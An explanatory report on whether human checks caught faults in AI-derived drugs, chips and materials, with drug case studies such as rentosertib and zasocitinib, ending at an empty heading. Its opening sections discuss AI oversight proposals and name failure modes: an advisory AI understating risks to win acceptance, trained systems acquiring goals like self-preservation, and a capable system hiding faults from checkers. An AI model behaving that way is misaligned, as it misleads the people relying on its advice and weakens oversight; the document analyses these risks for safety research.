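# AI-designed drugs, chips and materials: what human institutions checked before they were used

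## What counts as an AI-designed product, and what counts as a catch

Machine-learning systems can propose drug molecules, layouts for computer chips, circuit logic, and crystals that no one has made. They produce descriptions, such as a molecular structure, a set of coordinates, or a list of atoms and their positions. People then take anywhere from months to well over a decade to turn a description into a product. They select it from many candidates, make a sample, measure it, get permission to sell it where the law requires, and work out how to manufacture it in quantity. They can also reject it at most of these steps.

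By December 2026, chipmakers had been using machine-made layouts in production for years, but few AI-proposed materials were in commercial use. No drug commonly described as AI-discovered had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

How well people use their power to refuse AI-designed products matters to patients and customers. It is also relevant to an argument about AI systems far more capable than these design tools.

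### Proposals that leave the action to people

Some AI safety proposals would limit powerful systems to designing things or answering questions, and leave people to decide what to build and do. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that even systems well beyond human ability can safely propose designs, because design work splits into bounded tasks. In his scheme, one component talks with the client, another turns the conversation into a technical specification, and a core process generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives. No component is meant to improve itself or steer the world at large, which removes much of the reason to fear that the system will pursue goals of its own. Designs that pass screening and comparison with rival designs may be built, and experience in use informs the next round.

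Drexler calls human oversight "a source of value" because finding out what people want is part of designing for them. He also says that oversight is not enough, because a system that gives people what they think they want can still harm them. In biomedicine, he notes, law, regulation and institutional rules typically require oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical use.

A system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who take its advice. Drexler accepts this, and his answer depends on what the developers optimise. If they train the system to give whatever advice leads to the best expected result, its score depends partly on whether the client accepts the advice, so it can gain by understating costs and risks. If they instead train it to maximise the expected result *given that* the client follows the advice, the probability of acceptance no longer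 affects its score, and it gains nothing from flattery. The options may still be bad, so the result then depends on how good they are and how well they are assessed. He also expects commercial competition to favour appealing advice over sound advice unless something counteracts it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division of labour for a different reason. They worry that training a system to pursue goals, or to imitate people who do, may give it goals that nobody specified, such as self-preservation. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the data, another would compute the probability of an answer given a question, and both would explicitly track uncertainty. In research, the system would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories,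 and humans would perform or simulate those experiments and add the results to the data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) argues more formally that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare among the predictors training could produce, and that nothing in the training rewards them. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small. The proof covers hidden goals, but not harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or harm from people who misuse an honest predictor.

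A drug model with no hidden aim can still propose a molecule that damages the liver. Toxicology studies, chip simulations and X-ray measurements exist to find unintended mistakes of this kind. A design-only arrangement is safe only if someone catches them after the design stage, and the history of AI-derived drugs, chips and materials is one of the few places to look at whether people do. This evidence is limited because the design tools in these industries are narrow and their errors are unintentional. Engineers have not had to find a fault that a capable system was trying to hide, which would presumably be much harder. The proposals also include safeguards besides human checking. Drexler wants AI systems to criticise and monitor one another's plans, and Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks an action when its estimated risk of harm crosses a threshold.

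### How much of the design came from the machine

Before anyone can use a case as evidence about AI designs, they need to know what the AI did, because "AI-designed" can describe several different tasks. In drug discovery, a machine-learning system may find the target (the molecule in the body that the drug should act on), generate the drug's structure, or only rank candidates that chemists have already drawn, so that the chemists make the most promising ones first. Chip-layout tools take existing blocks and the connections between them and search for a good arrangement.

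These roles involve different claims, which need different tests. Proposing a target means claiming that acting on it will help patients. Proposing a structure means claiming that a particular molecule will bind, that the body will tolerate it, and that chemists can make it. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Phase 1 trials chiefly test the molecule's safety and how the body handles it, while Phase 2 trials test whether it works, which depends on the target and the biology behind it. A well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target can therefore do well in Phase 1 and fail in Phase 2. Ranking is the hardest role to audit because if a model ranks an excellent compound nine-thousandth, nobody will make it and discover the error.

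Sources differ in how they describe AI's role in designing zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in immune signalling. The startup Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The trade news site BioSpace calls it "designed with AI", without qualification. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, gave a fuller account in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. He said chemists at Nimbus designed the molecule and worked with a company called Schrödinger, which used "AI assisted design" to judge whether each compound fitted the right pocket of the enzyme. He said this let the chemists get through far more compounds. But he also said the drug's tight binding was roughly what the team expected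 from its "AI design features".

Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice in September 2026 that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", as quoted by AIAIAI.FYI. The compound, zasocitinib, dates from 2020. Nimbus had assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule should bind from the forces between atoms. Long before the current wave of AI, chemists relied on such simulations. AI did not discover the drug's target, TYK2, either. BioPharma Dive describes zasocitinib as one of many medicines in development against TYK2, the first of which, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, won approval for psoriasis in 2022.

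Most of the disagreement about zasocitinib goes away when each role is considered separately. AI did not supply the target, and by Heap's own account chemists designed the structure. Physics and machine learning together produced the ranking, in proportions that are hard to judge from outside. Calling the drug "AI-designed" therefore overstates AI's role. The looser term "AI-derived" covers any product whose target, structure or layout a machine-learning system proposed or substantially optimised, and zasocitinib qualifies only if the ranking counts as substantial optimisation. If the FDA approved the drug, that would be weak evidence on whether regulators can judge biology that a machine proposed, because no machine proposed the biology in this case.

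Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is near the other extreme. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the paper on its Phase 2a trial credits generative AI with both the target, a protein named TNIK, and the molecule. GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, is somewhere in between. The company describes it as "optimized using AI" for tight binding, high specificity and a longer life in the body.

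Counts of AI drugs tend to combine products that AI contributed to in different ways. A survey by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, covered 75 compounds that had reached clinical testing since 2015. They included small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI discovered, existing drugs for which AI suggested a new use, and compounds against targets that AI found. A success rate for that pool is an average over systems that did quite different jobs. The 2026 review *Computer-aided drug discovery* reports that, for every candidate in its table, AI helped to choose targets, generate molecular frameworks or balance several properties at once, but reaching the clinic took extensive medicinal chemistry and experiment. It warns against taking the table as evidence that AI raises clinical success rates.

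### Check, catch and miss

A check is a step at which people or their tools can stop a design, change it or send it back. Examples include a laboratory assay, a regulator's review and a program that looks for wires too close together on a chip. A catch occurs when a check finds a real fault and people stop or change the design because of it. A miss occurs when a faulty design passes a check that was meant to find that kind of fault.

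An undetected fault counts as a miss only if the check was meant to find that kind of fault. A safe but ineffective drug that passes a Phase 1 trial is not a miss, because nobody runs a Phase 1 trial mainly to learn whether a drug works. If a tester reports a fault and managers go ahead anyway, that does count as a miss, even though the test itself worked. Misses come to light only when a later test or years of use expose the fault, so any count of them is a minimum.

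Many faults begin with the proxy score, the quantity a model optimises in place of the real goal. A program cannot directly compute whether a molecule will help a patient, so it computes something like predicted binding strength. A chip tool may minimise the estimated length of the wires because fully calculating the chip's performance would take too long to repeat for thousands of layouts. Up to a point, a better proxy score usually means a better design, but under heavy optimisation the score can keep improving when the design does not, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues warn of the same effect in AI agents, where a small ambiguity in the goal people give the system grows into a serious failure as the system uses more computation to plan. In design work, this happens because a search through millions of candidates for the highest score finds good designs along with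 those whose scores are most overestimated.

Many designs are also dropped without anyone having found a fault, because a company may run short of money or a rival may get to market first. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug candidate, went no further than Phase 1 despite a favourable safety profile. In discussing the case, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often combine efficacy results with competition and business strategy, and need not reflect a problem with the molecule. Counting every abandoned drug as a catch would overstate how well the checks work. Taking every announcement about strategy at face value would understate it, since a company with disappointing data has reasons to play them down. The workable rule is to count a catch only where there is a record of a specific fault and of people acting on it, and to treat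 the remaining stops as unexplained.

A delay alone does not count as a catch. If a regulator spends an extra six months on an application and then approves the drug with no changes, the review caught nothing. But if the reviewers use those months to find a toxic effect at the proposed dose and approve a lower one, that is a catch, even though the drug still reaches the market.

### What a second check adds

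AI-derived products usually go through several checks, which can differ greatly in how much safer they make the next product. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 designs, of which 50 are good, and a check passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Then 45 good designs and 95 bad ones pass. Although the check stops 855 bad designs, only 32% of those that pass are good, because bad designs were so common at the start. If half of the 1,000 had been good, 90% of those that passed the same check would have been good.

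If a second check has the same pass rates and is independent of the first, it passes 90% of the 45 good designs and 10% of the 95 bad ones, leaving 40.5 and 9.5 on average. Good designs now make up 81% of those remaining. In terms of odds, the ratio of good to bad designs starts at 1 to 19, and each pass multiplies it by 0.9/0.1, or 9. It is 9 to 19 after one pass and 81 to 19 after two.

Two checks are independent only if bad designs that passed the first are no more likely than other bad designs to pass the second, and good designs that failed the first are no more likely than other good designs to fail the second. If both checks make exactly the same errors, the second passes the same 140 designs and the good share stays at 32%. Real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the 95 bad designs that passed the first check have a fault that the second can't detect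 either, and the second works normally on everything else. About 52 bad designs then pass both checks, along with the 40.5 good ones.

| Checks applied | Good designs left | Bad designs left | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, with half of the first check's misses invisible to the second | 40.5 | about 52 | 44% |
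| Two, independent | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

Partial overlap between two checks removes most of the benefit of the second. The paperwork doesn't show this, because a product gets the same two certificates whether the checks overlap or are independent. A second check also rejects some good designs even when it works. In the independent case, the two checks together reject nearly a fifth of them.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety proposals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that one instance of the Scientist AI could guard another for redundancy when the stakes are high. The guard would judge whether releasing the first instance's answer might cause harm, and because this is a different question from the one the first instance answered, the check should have some independence. But two instances that learned from the same data will share the gaps in those data. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and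 colleagues state explicitly that their safety result holds relative to what one can infer from the available evidence, so it does not cover a hazard that has left no trace in that evidence.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI and independent verification as complementary for a system in practical use. For drugs, chips and materials, independent verification is most likely to come from physical measurement. A contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument can spoil a measurement, but these errors are unrelated to what the model learned. The measurement becomes less independent when developers train the model on results from the same assay they later use to check its designs, because a systematic error in the assay then affects both the design and the test.

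## From a model's output to permission to test a drug in people

Rentosertib, the lung-scarring drug from Insilico Medicine, is a useful molecule to follow because software ranked its target and generated structures for it, and its developers then published much of the laboratory work. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe the path from patient data to the first human trials. Insilico owns the drug and sells the software, so the account is detailed but not neutral. (Older documents call the same compound INS018_055 or ISM001-055.)

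### Choosing the target

People chose the disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. Insilico then ran PandaOmics, a program that ranks genes by how promising they look as drug targets. The inputs were 15 public datasets of gene activity (11 from lung tissue and four from blood), maps of how proteins interact, and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials. Several algorithms scored the genes, and the program combined the scores into one list.

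To test the rankings, Insilico trained its models on data from before a cutoff date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This measures how well the models predict companies' choices, which are only a proxy for what patients need. Companies often take up targets that turn out to be useless, and Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets in this disease failed to yield effective therapies.

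People also restricted the list to kinases, which are enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and to receptors of the same kind. They turned on filters for novelty and for whether a small molecule could plausibly block the protein. TNIK came first among five top candidates. Insilico's companion post, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, instead mentions 20 targets for validation, from which the team picked TNIK for thorough study. In both accounts, the program ranked the targets and people decided to spend money on the top one.

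Ren and colleagues say the algorithm selected TNIK partly because nobody had studied it as a target in this disease. A new target means less competition, but a novelty filter also tends to select targets with little evidence behind them. There was already some evidence for TNIK. Earlier researchers had linked it to several signalling pathways that drive scarring, and a known TNIK blocker had reduced a scarring-related change in lung cells.

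The first check on the target used a separate dataset covering 32 diseased and 28 control lungs. TNIK was more active in three types of cell from the diseased lungs, including the cells that lay down scar tissue. That fits the hypothesis, but a gene can be more active in diseased tissue because it causes the damage, responds to it or helps repair it. The team also simulated removing the gene, which was another calculation on the same data. In a more demanding physical experiment, the researchers lowered TNIK levels in cultured lung cells, and the cells responded less to a chemical signal that promotes scarring.

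### Generating and making the molecules

People again set the constraints for the molecule's design. They targeted the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, because many kinase drugs work there. They also required any structure to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid and to fill a cavity behind the pocket with an oily group. Such cavities vary more between kinases than the pocket does, so filling one should help a drug act on TNIK and not on related kinases.

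A second program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel. It scored each proposed structure for its fit to the pocket and the two contacts, and penalised those that looked hard to make or fell outside set ranges for properties such as size and oiliness. Each model could build on the structures and scores from the others during the run. According to the companion post, Insilico's scientists also gave feedback on the output.

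The team picked compounds that looked new, drug-like and practical to make, and had them synthesised. The body of the article doesn't report how many structures the models generated or how many the chemists made, so a reader can't work out what share of the proposals succeeded.

Synthesis is itself a check, because chemists may find that they can't make a molecule or that it falls apart. They use standard instruments to confirm that they have made the intended structure. The laboratory then tests potency by mixing the compound with the purified enzyme and finding the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity, known as the IC50. A lower IC50 means the compound is more potent. The early rounds produced compounds that bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations, so the software's main prediction about them was right.

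The same compounds then did badly in tests of how the body would handle them. Enzymes in human and mouse liver extracts broke them down quickly, which suggests a patient would clear the drug before it could do much. The compounds also dissolved poorly and blocked some of the liver enzymes that dispose of other medicines, so taking them with those medicines could be dangerous. A test on purified TNIK can't detect these faults, and the software's property filters hadn't screened them out.

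The researchers revised the structure, and this round of changes produced rentosertib. The problem was clearly caught, but it is less certain who fixed it. The companion post credits the generative software with raising solubility while keeping potency, whereas Insilico Medicine's *A Phase 2 Readout Generates Excitement* (2024) says the software aided the company's chemists and biologists.

### Selectivity, cells and animals

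Humans have more than 500 kinases, many with similar ATP pockets, so a drug meant for one can easily hit others. Eurofins, a contract laboratory, tested rentosertib against 430 of them, and the 42 strongest hits were then measured more fully. TNIK was the most inhibited, with an IC50 of 31 nanomolar. Several other kinases were also inhibited at concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar, including TGFBR1, a receptor for one of the main scarring signals.

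Ren and colleagues present this spread as an advantage, because most of the extra kinases also regulate scarring. It may well help patients, but it makes the drug a poor test of the AI's claim about TNIK. In a kidney experiment, the researchers' comparison drug, a known blocker of TGFBR1 (also called ALK5), reduced scarring too. If rentosertib works in an animal, some of the effect could therefore come from blocking TGFBR1. The experiment that lowered TNIK without any drug partly addresses this, since the cells changed in much the same way as they did with rentosertib. However, those cells came from a lung tumour, and the animal studies did not test lowering TNIK without a drug.

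Cell tests can show whether a drug that blocks an enzyme in a dish also has an effect in cells, and whether it kills them at useful doses. In a standard line of lung fibroblasts, the cells that form scar tissue, rentosertib halved a marker of scarring at 27 nanomolar. Killing half the cells took a concentration about 3,000 times as high. Fibroblasts from three patients responded at lower concentrations than those from three healthy donors, which the researchers took as a sign that the drug is more potent in the disease. But in cells from the airway lining, two of the three healthy donors' samples were more sensitive than any of the patients'. Both results are weak evidence because each group had only three donors.

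In the main animal test, a contract laboratory injured the lungs of mice with bleomycin, a drug that causes scarring, and began treating them with the candidate drug a week later. The scarred area shrank by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three-quarters at the two higher doses. Lung function improved about as much as it did with nintedanib, an approved drug that slows the human disease without curing it. Other laboratories reported benefits in rats that inhaled the candidate drug and in models of kidney and skin scarring.

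These results show that the drug reaches living tissue and interferes with scarring there, but they are weaker evidence about patients. The mice were eight weeks old and had a recent chemical injury, while most patients are over 60 and have a disease that has advanced gradually and has no known cause.

It isn't clear how much the animal results influenced the choice of rentosertib as the candidate for human testing. According to the companion post, Insilico formally chose it after these studies, in early 2021. Insilico's 2024 account places several of the animal studies after the choice, in which case they confirmed a decision already made. The company's dates for the nomination also differ. Insilico Medicine's *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic* gives December 2020, and the 2024 account gives February 2021.

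### What the counts show for zasocitinib

The developers of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Nimbus Therapeutics, published better numbers. The pill targets TYK2, which has three close relatives, and drugs that block those relatives carry known risks of heart problems and blood clots. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes two attempts to block TYK2 alone.

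The first attempt targeted the enzyme's active site. Chemists and modellers drew up 4,000 candidate molecules and scored them with free energy perturbation, a simulation that gradually turns one molecule into another to calculate how much more tightly one of them binds. They used such calculations to predict potency, selectivity and solubility, and chose 46 molecules to make based on the predictions. Nine met all three criteria in the laboratory.

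Experiments rejected 37 (80%) of the 46 molecules that the calculations had picked out of 4,000. A success rate of one in five may still be excellent, since chemists without the calculations might have had to make hundreds of compounds to find nine that passed. But there was no comparison group, and nobody knows how many of the 3,954 unmade molecules would have passed. A high place in the computed ranking was poor evidence that a molecule would meet the whole specification, and ordinary laboratory tests revealed which ones failed. The figure of more than 13,000 compounds assessed over the whole programme mostly measures how much computing the team did.

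This attempt produced a candidate, but the team set it aside. Scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb had shown that drugs could distinguish TYK2 from its relatives much better by binding to a different, regulatory part of the enzyme. The team's candidate was only moderately selective against two of the three relatives, but it had met the project's criteria. Setting it aside was therefore a change of strategy rather than a response to a failed check, although it probably altered the final drug more than any single test did.

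In the second attempt, the first structures that the team designed with the simulations were potent and selective, but problems with absorption and metabolism held them back. Rentosertib's early leads had the same kind of problem. The team also screened 2.4 million purchasable compounds by computer and found three families of hits. People picked one family because it resembled a structure that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. From then on, the team ran quick checks of properties such as permeability before the computationally demanding potency calculations, and they had zasocitinib within two years of the change of direction.

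In selectivity tests at 1,000 nanomolar, zasocitinib inhibited only one of 631 kinases by more than half, and that one by 54%, according to Extrapolations. Graham Heap of Takeda told Dermatology Times that it bound TYK2 about 1.7 million times as strongly as JAK1, a related kinase, compared with 87 times for the approved drug deucravacitinib. Takeda also tested it in blood from healthy volunteers, because a large ratio in purified proteins need not mean a large difference in a person. Three crystal structures from the zasocitinib discovery paper are in RCSB PDB, the public archive of measured protein structures. For rentosertib, Ren and colleagues show only a predicted position in its target's pocket. They measured that it binds tightly but did not establish exactly how.

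### Toxicology and manufacturing

A drug that gets through all this must still be tested for toxicity in animals. Regulators usually expect studies in two species, including one that is not a rodent, under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), rules on records and procedures that allow the results to be audited. The laboratory gives groups of animals rising doses, monitors their blood and behaviour, and examines their organs after death. Separate studies look for damage to DNA and for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system.

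Toxicology can stop a drug, but more often it sets the dose. Suppose the highest dose that causes no harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The FDA's standard conversion divides this by about 6.2 to allow for the difference in body size, giving about 8 milligrams per kilogram for a human. Dividing by a safety factor of 10 gives 0.8 milligrams per kilogram, or about 48 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. If a second species is more sensitive, the lower human dose normally applies.

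Animal studies usually don't detect rare harms. If a drug injures one animal in 1,000, a study that doses 40 animals has about a 4% chance of including even one case. Animals also can't report a headache, and some toxic effects occur only in humans. When harms like these turn up later, the animal studies should not necessarily have caught them.

A generative model proposes a molecule, but the factory produces a powder with impurities, a particular crystal form and a limited shelf life, none of which the model covers. In manufacturing checks, chemists test each batch for identity, purity and stability, and compare the material for people with the material given to the animals. Only this kind of testing will find a toxic by-product, which can make a well-designed molecule unsafe.

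Little toxicology data is public, either. Ren and colleagues give toxicology one clause in the body of their article, describing a favourable safety profile, although they published the full protocols of the first three human trials alongside it. Even less is public about ISM6331, another Insilico compound, which blocks TEAD, a family of proteins that switch on growth genes in some cancers. The project narrowed more than 6,000 generated molecules to this one. Li, Wan and colleagues state in a conference abstract, *ISM6331, a novel and potent pan-TEAD inhibitor, exhibits strong anti-tumor activity*, that animals tolerated it well in GLP studies. The review *Targeting TEAD in cancer* found no preclinical or clinical reports on ISM6331's safety, although a Phase 1 trial was already under way.

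In August 2026 the FDA gave ISM6331 Fast Track status for a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The status brings closer contact with the agency but, as *Redefining drug discovery* points out, doesn't establish that the drug works. It also doesn't give people outside the company and the regulators the missing safety information.

### The IND, the clinical hold and the ethics committee

In the United States, the developer puts the results into an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. It contains the animal data, the manufacturing information, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. FDA specialists in chemistry, toxicology and medicine have 30 days to review it. If they raise no objection in that time, the trial may begin.

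The FDA stops a trial by imposing a clinical hold. It can impose one before a Phase 1 trial if the drug would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the application lacks the information to judge that risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading or incomplete. A hold can also be partial, for instance allowing a trial only below a certain dose. The company has to fix the problem and wait for the agency to lift the hold. A hold counts as a catch when it is based on a specific fault in the drug or its dose, but not when the company only has to supply missing paperwork.

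These grounds do not include doubt about whether the drug will work, so a harmless molecule aimed at the wrong target should pass this review. The reviewers also have no particular reason to examine the model that proposed the molecule. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery. In *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Niazi (2026) proposes that developers supply more evidence for an AI prediction when the consequences of relying on it are greater, but offers this as a conceptual guide, not a rule. Judging only the molecule keeps the review independent of the model, but reviewers who never examine the model are unlikely to notice when similar software has given several companies' drugs the same fault.

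An ethics committee must also approve the trial. Its members ask whether the risks are reasonable given the possible benefits, whether the consent form includes what volunteers need to know, and whether recruitment and payment pressure them to take part. They can require changes or reject the trial. They generally work from the developer's summary of the animal data, so they are better able to recognize an unfair trial than to detect a hidden toxic effect.

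Rentosertib was first given to people in Australia, where the review process is different. For most early trials there, an ethics committee reviews the study, and the developer notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the data beforehand. The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the rentosertib study, and in November 2021 researchers began giving eight healthy volunteers 100 micrograms of the drug intravenously.

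At 100 micrograms, the dose was at the usual ceiling for a microdose under international guidelines, which require fewer animal studies for doses this small. A microdose shows how the body distributes and clears a drug but is too small to reveal most harms. A few months later, a New Zealand ethics committee gave the approval that mattered more for safety, for a Phase 1 trial that started at 10 milligrams by mouth, a hundred times as much. The FDA's review came later, because a trial at US sites needs an investigational new drug application (IND). One such trial had begun recruiting patients by 2024.

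### Why most preclinical catches stay unpublished

The problems described above are public because the projects still led to successful drugs. Ren and colleagues mention the faults in their early leads while explaining how they fixed them, and Schrödinger gives its count of 46 and nine in a case study that promotes its software. A team whose project ended because every lead damaged the liver would have no successful drug to write about.

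Companies have little reason to publish such failures. Trial registries cover studies in people, so a drug that fails in rats needs no entry. Publishing which structures are toxic would help competitors, and a firm that sells design software gains little by advertising the designs that went wrong. The FDA generally may not reveal that an IND exists unless the company has already made it public. A hold imposed before the first dose therefore tends to become known only when the company tells its investors.

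Niazi calls failures of AI predictions in prospective use "markedly underreported" and warns that success on past data doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on new compounds. When failures go unreported, outsiders have to judge the models on past data and a few successful drugs. Developers who train on published results also see too few of the molecules that didn't work, so their next models may repeat mistakes that another company's chemists have already caught.

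The missing cases make the models look more accurate than they are, because many of their worst proposals are never made public. They also make the preclinical checks look less useful than they are. When toxicologists stop a faulty drug, there is usually no public record of it, but a faulty drug they miss goes into a registered human trial, where people can see it fail. Counting published cases would therefore understate the share of faults that laboratories catch before the first human dose, and the public record doesn't show by how much.

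## Clinical trials that stopped AI-derived drugs

Once a drug enters a registered trial in people, its developer can't drop it unnoticed. Outsiders may still struggle to learn why a trial stopped, because the company that decides to stop it usually also writes the announcement.

Several parties can end a trial. The doctors who run it, called investigators, can take patients off the drug and must report serious harm. Many larger trials have an independent safety board that reviews results during the trial and can recommend stopping. The regulator can impose a clinical hold. The sponsor, normally the company paying for the trial, can stop it at any time and for any reason. As far as published accounts show, the sponsor or its partner made the decision in every case described here. Investigators or safety boards may have prompted some of these decisions, but companies rarely publish the advice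 they receive.

### DSP-1181 and EXS-21546

In January 2020, Exscientia, a British company that designed molecules with machine learning, announced the first AI-designed drug to enter a human trial. The drug, DSP-1181, activates the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A, and the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma (now Sumitomo Pharma) hoped to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder with it. According to the partners' statement in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development*, the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. Sumitomo ran the Phase 1 trial in Japan.

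Two years later Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned the drug because it did not meet the study's criteria, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Criteria in a Phase 1 trial can concern side effects, the amount of drug that reaches the blood, or an early sign of activity, and Sumitomo's explanation could refer to any of these. Side effects seem the least likely reason, since the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* calls the drug's safety profile favourable. Andrew Hopkins, then Exscientia's chief executive, told Endpoints News that his company's job was only to design the molecule and that Sumitomo made the clinical decisions. Because no specific fault was named, this can't count as a case where a trial found a fault in an AI-designed drug.

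Whatever went wrong with DSP-1181, Sumitomo did not give up on the design method or on the drug's target, the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A. Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026) still lists DSP-0038, a compound from the same collaboration for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. DSP-0038 also activates 5-HT1A, and it blocks a second serotonin receptor.

Exscientia had more control over its next drug, EXS-21546, which it began testing in people in December 2020. Tumours can suppress nearby immune cells with adenosine, which acts on the A2A receptor. EXS-21546 blocks that receptor. Exscientia was testing it with Opdivo, an approved cancer immunotherapy, when it ended the trial in October 2023. The company said "it will be challenging for '546 to reach a suitable therapeutic index", as quoted in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).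 The therapeutic index is the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one.

Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, link the decision to a competitor's data. Results from a rival drug can be good evidence when both drugs act on the same receptor, because they show how strongly a drug must block it to have an effect and what side effects follow. They are weaker evidence about faults specific to one molecule. Exscientia ended the trial because it predicted a specific fault. It probably caught a real problem, but ending the trial meant that nobody would find out whether the prediction was right.

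### Three drugs that did not help patients

BEN-2293 was an ointment for eczema from BenevolentAI, a London company. The company's software searched a knowledge graph, a large network of reported links between genes, diseases and drugs. It proposed the Trk receptors, which respond to nerve growth factors, as a target. BenevolentAI enrolled 91 adults with mild to moderate eczema in a 28-day Phase 2a trial. In April 2023 the company reported that the ointment had met the safety goal but missed the efficacy goals for both itch and inflammation. Within weeks it announced that it would cut up to 180 jobs.

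The trial worked as a check on the drug, but a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. If the 91 patients had been split evenly between the drug and a placebo, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). It would probably have missed a benefit half that large. Small Phase 2 trials reject some useful drugs for this reason, although a company looking for a strong competitor to existing eczema treatments may not want a drug with an effect that small.

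Recursion Pharmaceuticals, a US company, used AI to find a new use for an existing molecule, REC-994. Its software analysed images of cells that researchers had disturbed in various ways, and the company used the results to pick the molecule as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The drug met its safety goal in the Phase 2 trial, SYCAMORE. Brain lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs.

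That looks like a large effect, but in groups of 20 patients it would be a difference of four or five people. Recursion kept following the patients in an extension study. It dropped REC-994 in May 2025 after the longer data did not show sustained improvement, as Andrew Ryscavage, a biotech founder, recounts in MedCity News' *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*. A company relying on the first result alone could have started a much larger and more expensive trial.

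Money may also have influenced the decision to end REC-994. Recursion ended two other clinical programmes at the same time, REC-2282 for a genetic tumour disorder and REC-3964 for a bowel infection, and paused a fourth. A company that has to cut programmes will naturally start with the drugs that have the weakest data, so both explanations can be true. The lack of lasting improvement is a specific enough fault to count REC-994 as a drug that clinical testing stopped.

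Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a candidate treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. Verge tested it in patients in a Phase 1b trial, an early trial that can also look for signs of benefit. The main efficacy measure was neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. Its level should have fallen if the drug protected nerve cells, but it rose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's prominent setbacks.

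A rising level could mean that the drug did nothing while the disease advanced, or that the drug itself did some damage. The first explanation is enough to count this as a case where a trial caught a drug's lack of benefit. Verge later shifted from developing its own drugs towards partnerships based on its software.

### Deaths in the trial of SGR-2921

Schrödinger, the company whose simulations helped chemists find zasocitinib, developed SGR-2921 for leukaemia. The drug blocks CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to start copying their DNA. In August 2025 Schrödinger ended the programme after two patients died in the Phase 1 trial and it considered both deaths related to treatment.

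The trial used dose escalation, in which doctors raise the dose from one small group of patients to the next. In a common version, they treat three patients and raise the dose if none has a serious toxic effect. If a dose seriously harms one patient in five, the chance that none of the three is harmed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so doctors would go past that dose about half the time. They accept this risk in cancer trials because the patients are very ill and a dose that is too low is unlikely to help them.

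The trial revealed the fault only after patients had died. Without the results of the animal studies, nobody outside the company can tell whether those studies had shown signs of it. Deaths in advanced leukaemia are also difficult to attribute to a drug, because the disease often kills patients through the same infections and bleeding that a toxic drug can cause.

SGR-2921 is a doubtful example of AI design. IntuitionLabs includes it in its survey but describes Schrödinger's platform as physics-based, so it poses the same classification problem as zasocitinib. The deaths are evidence about how early-stage cancer trials find harm, but much weaker evidence about the safety of molecules that machine-learning systems propose.

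### A Phase 3 failure and some business decisions

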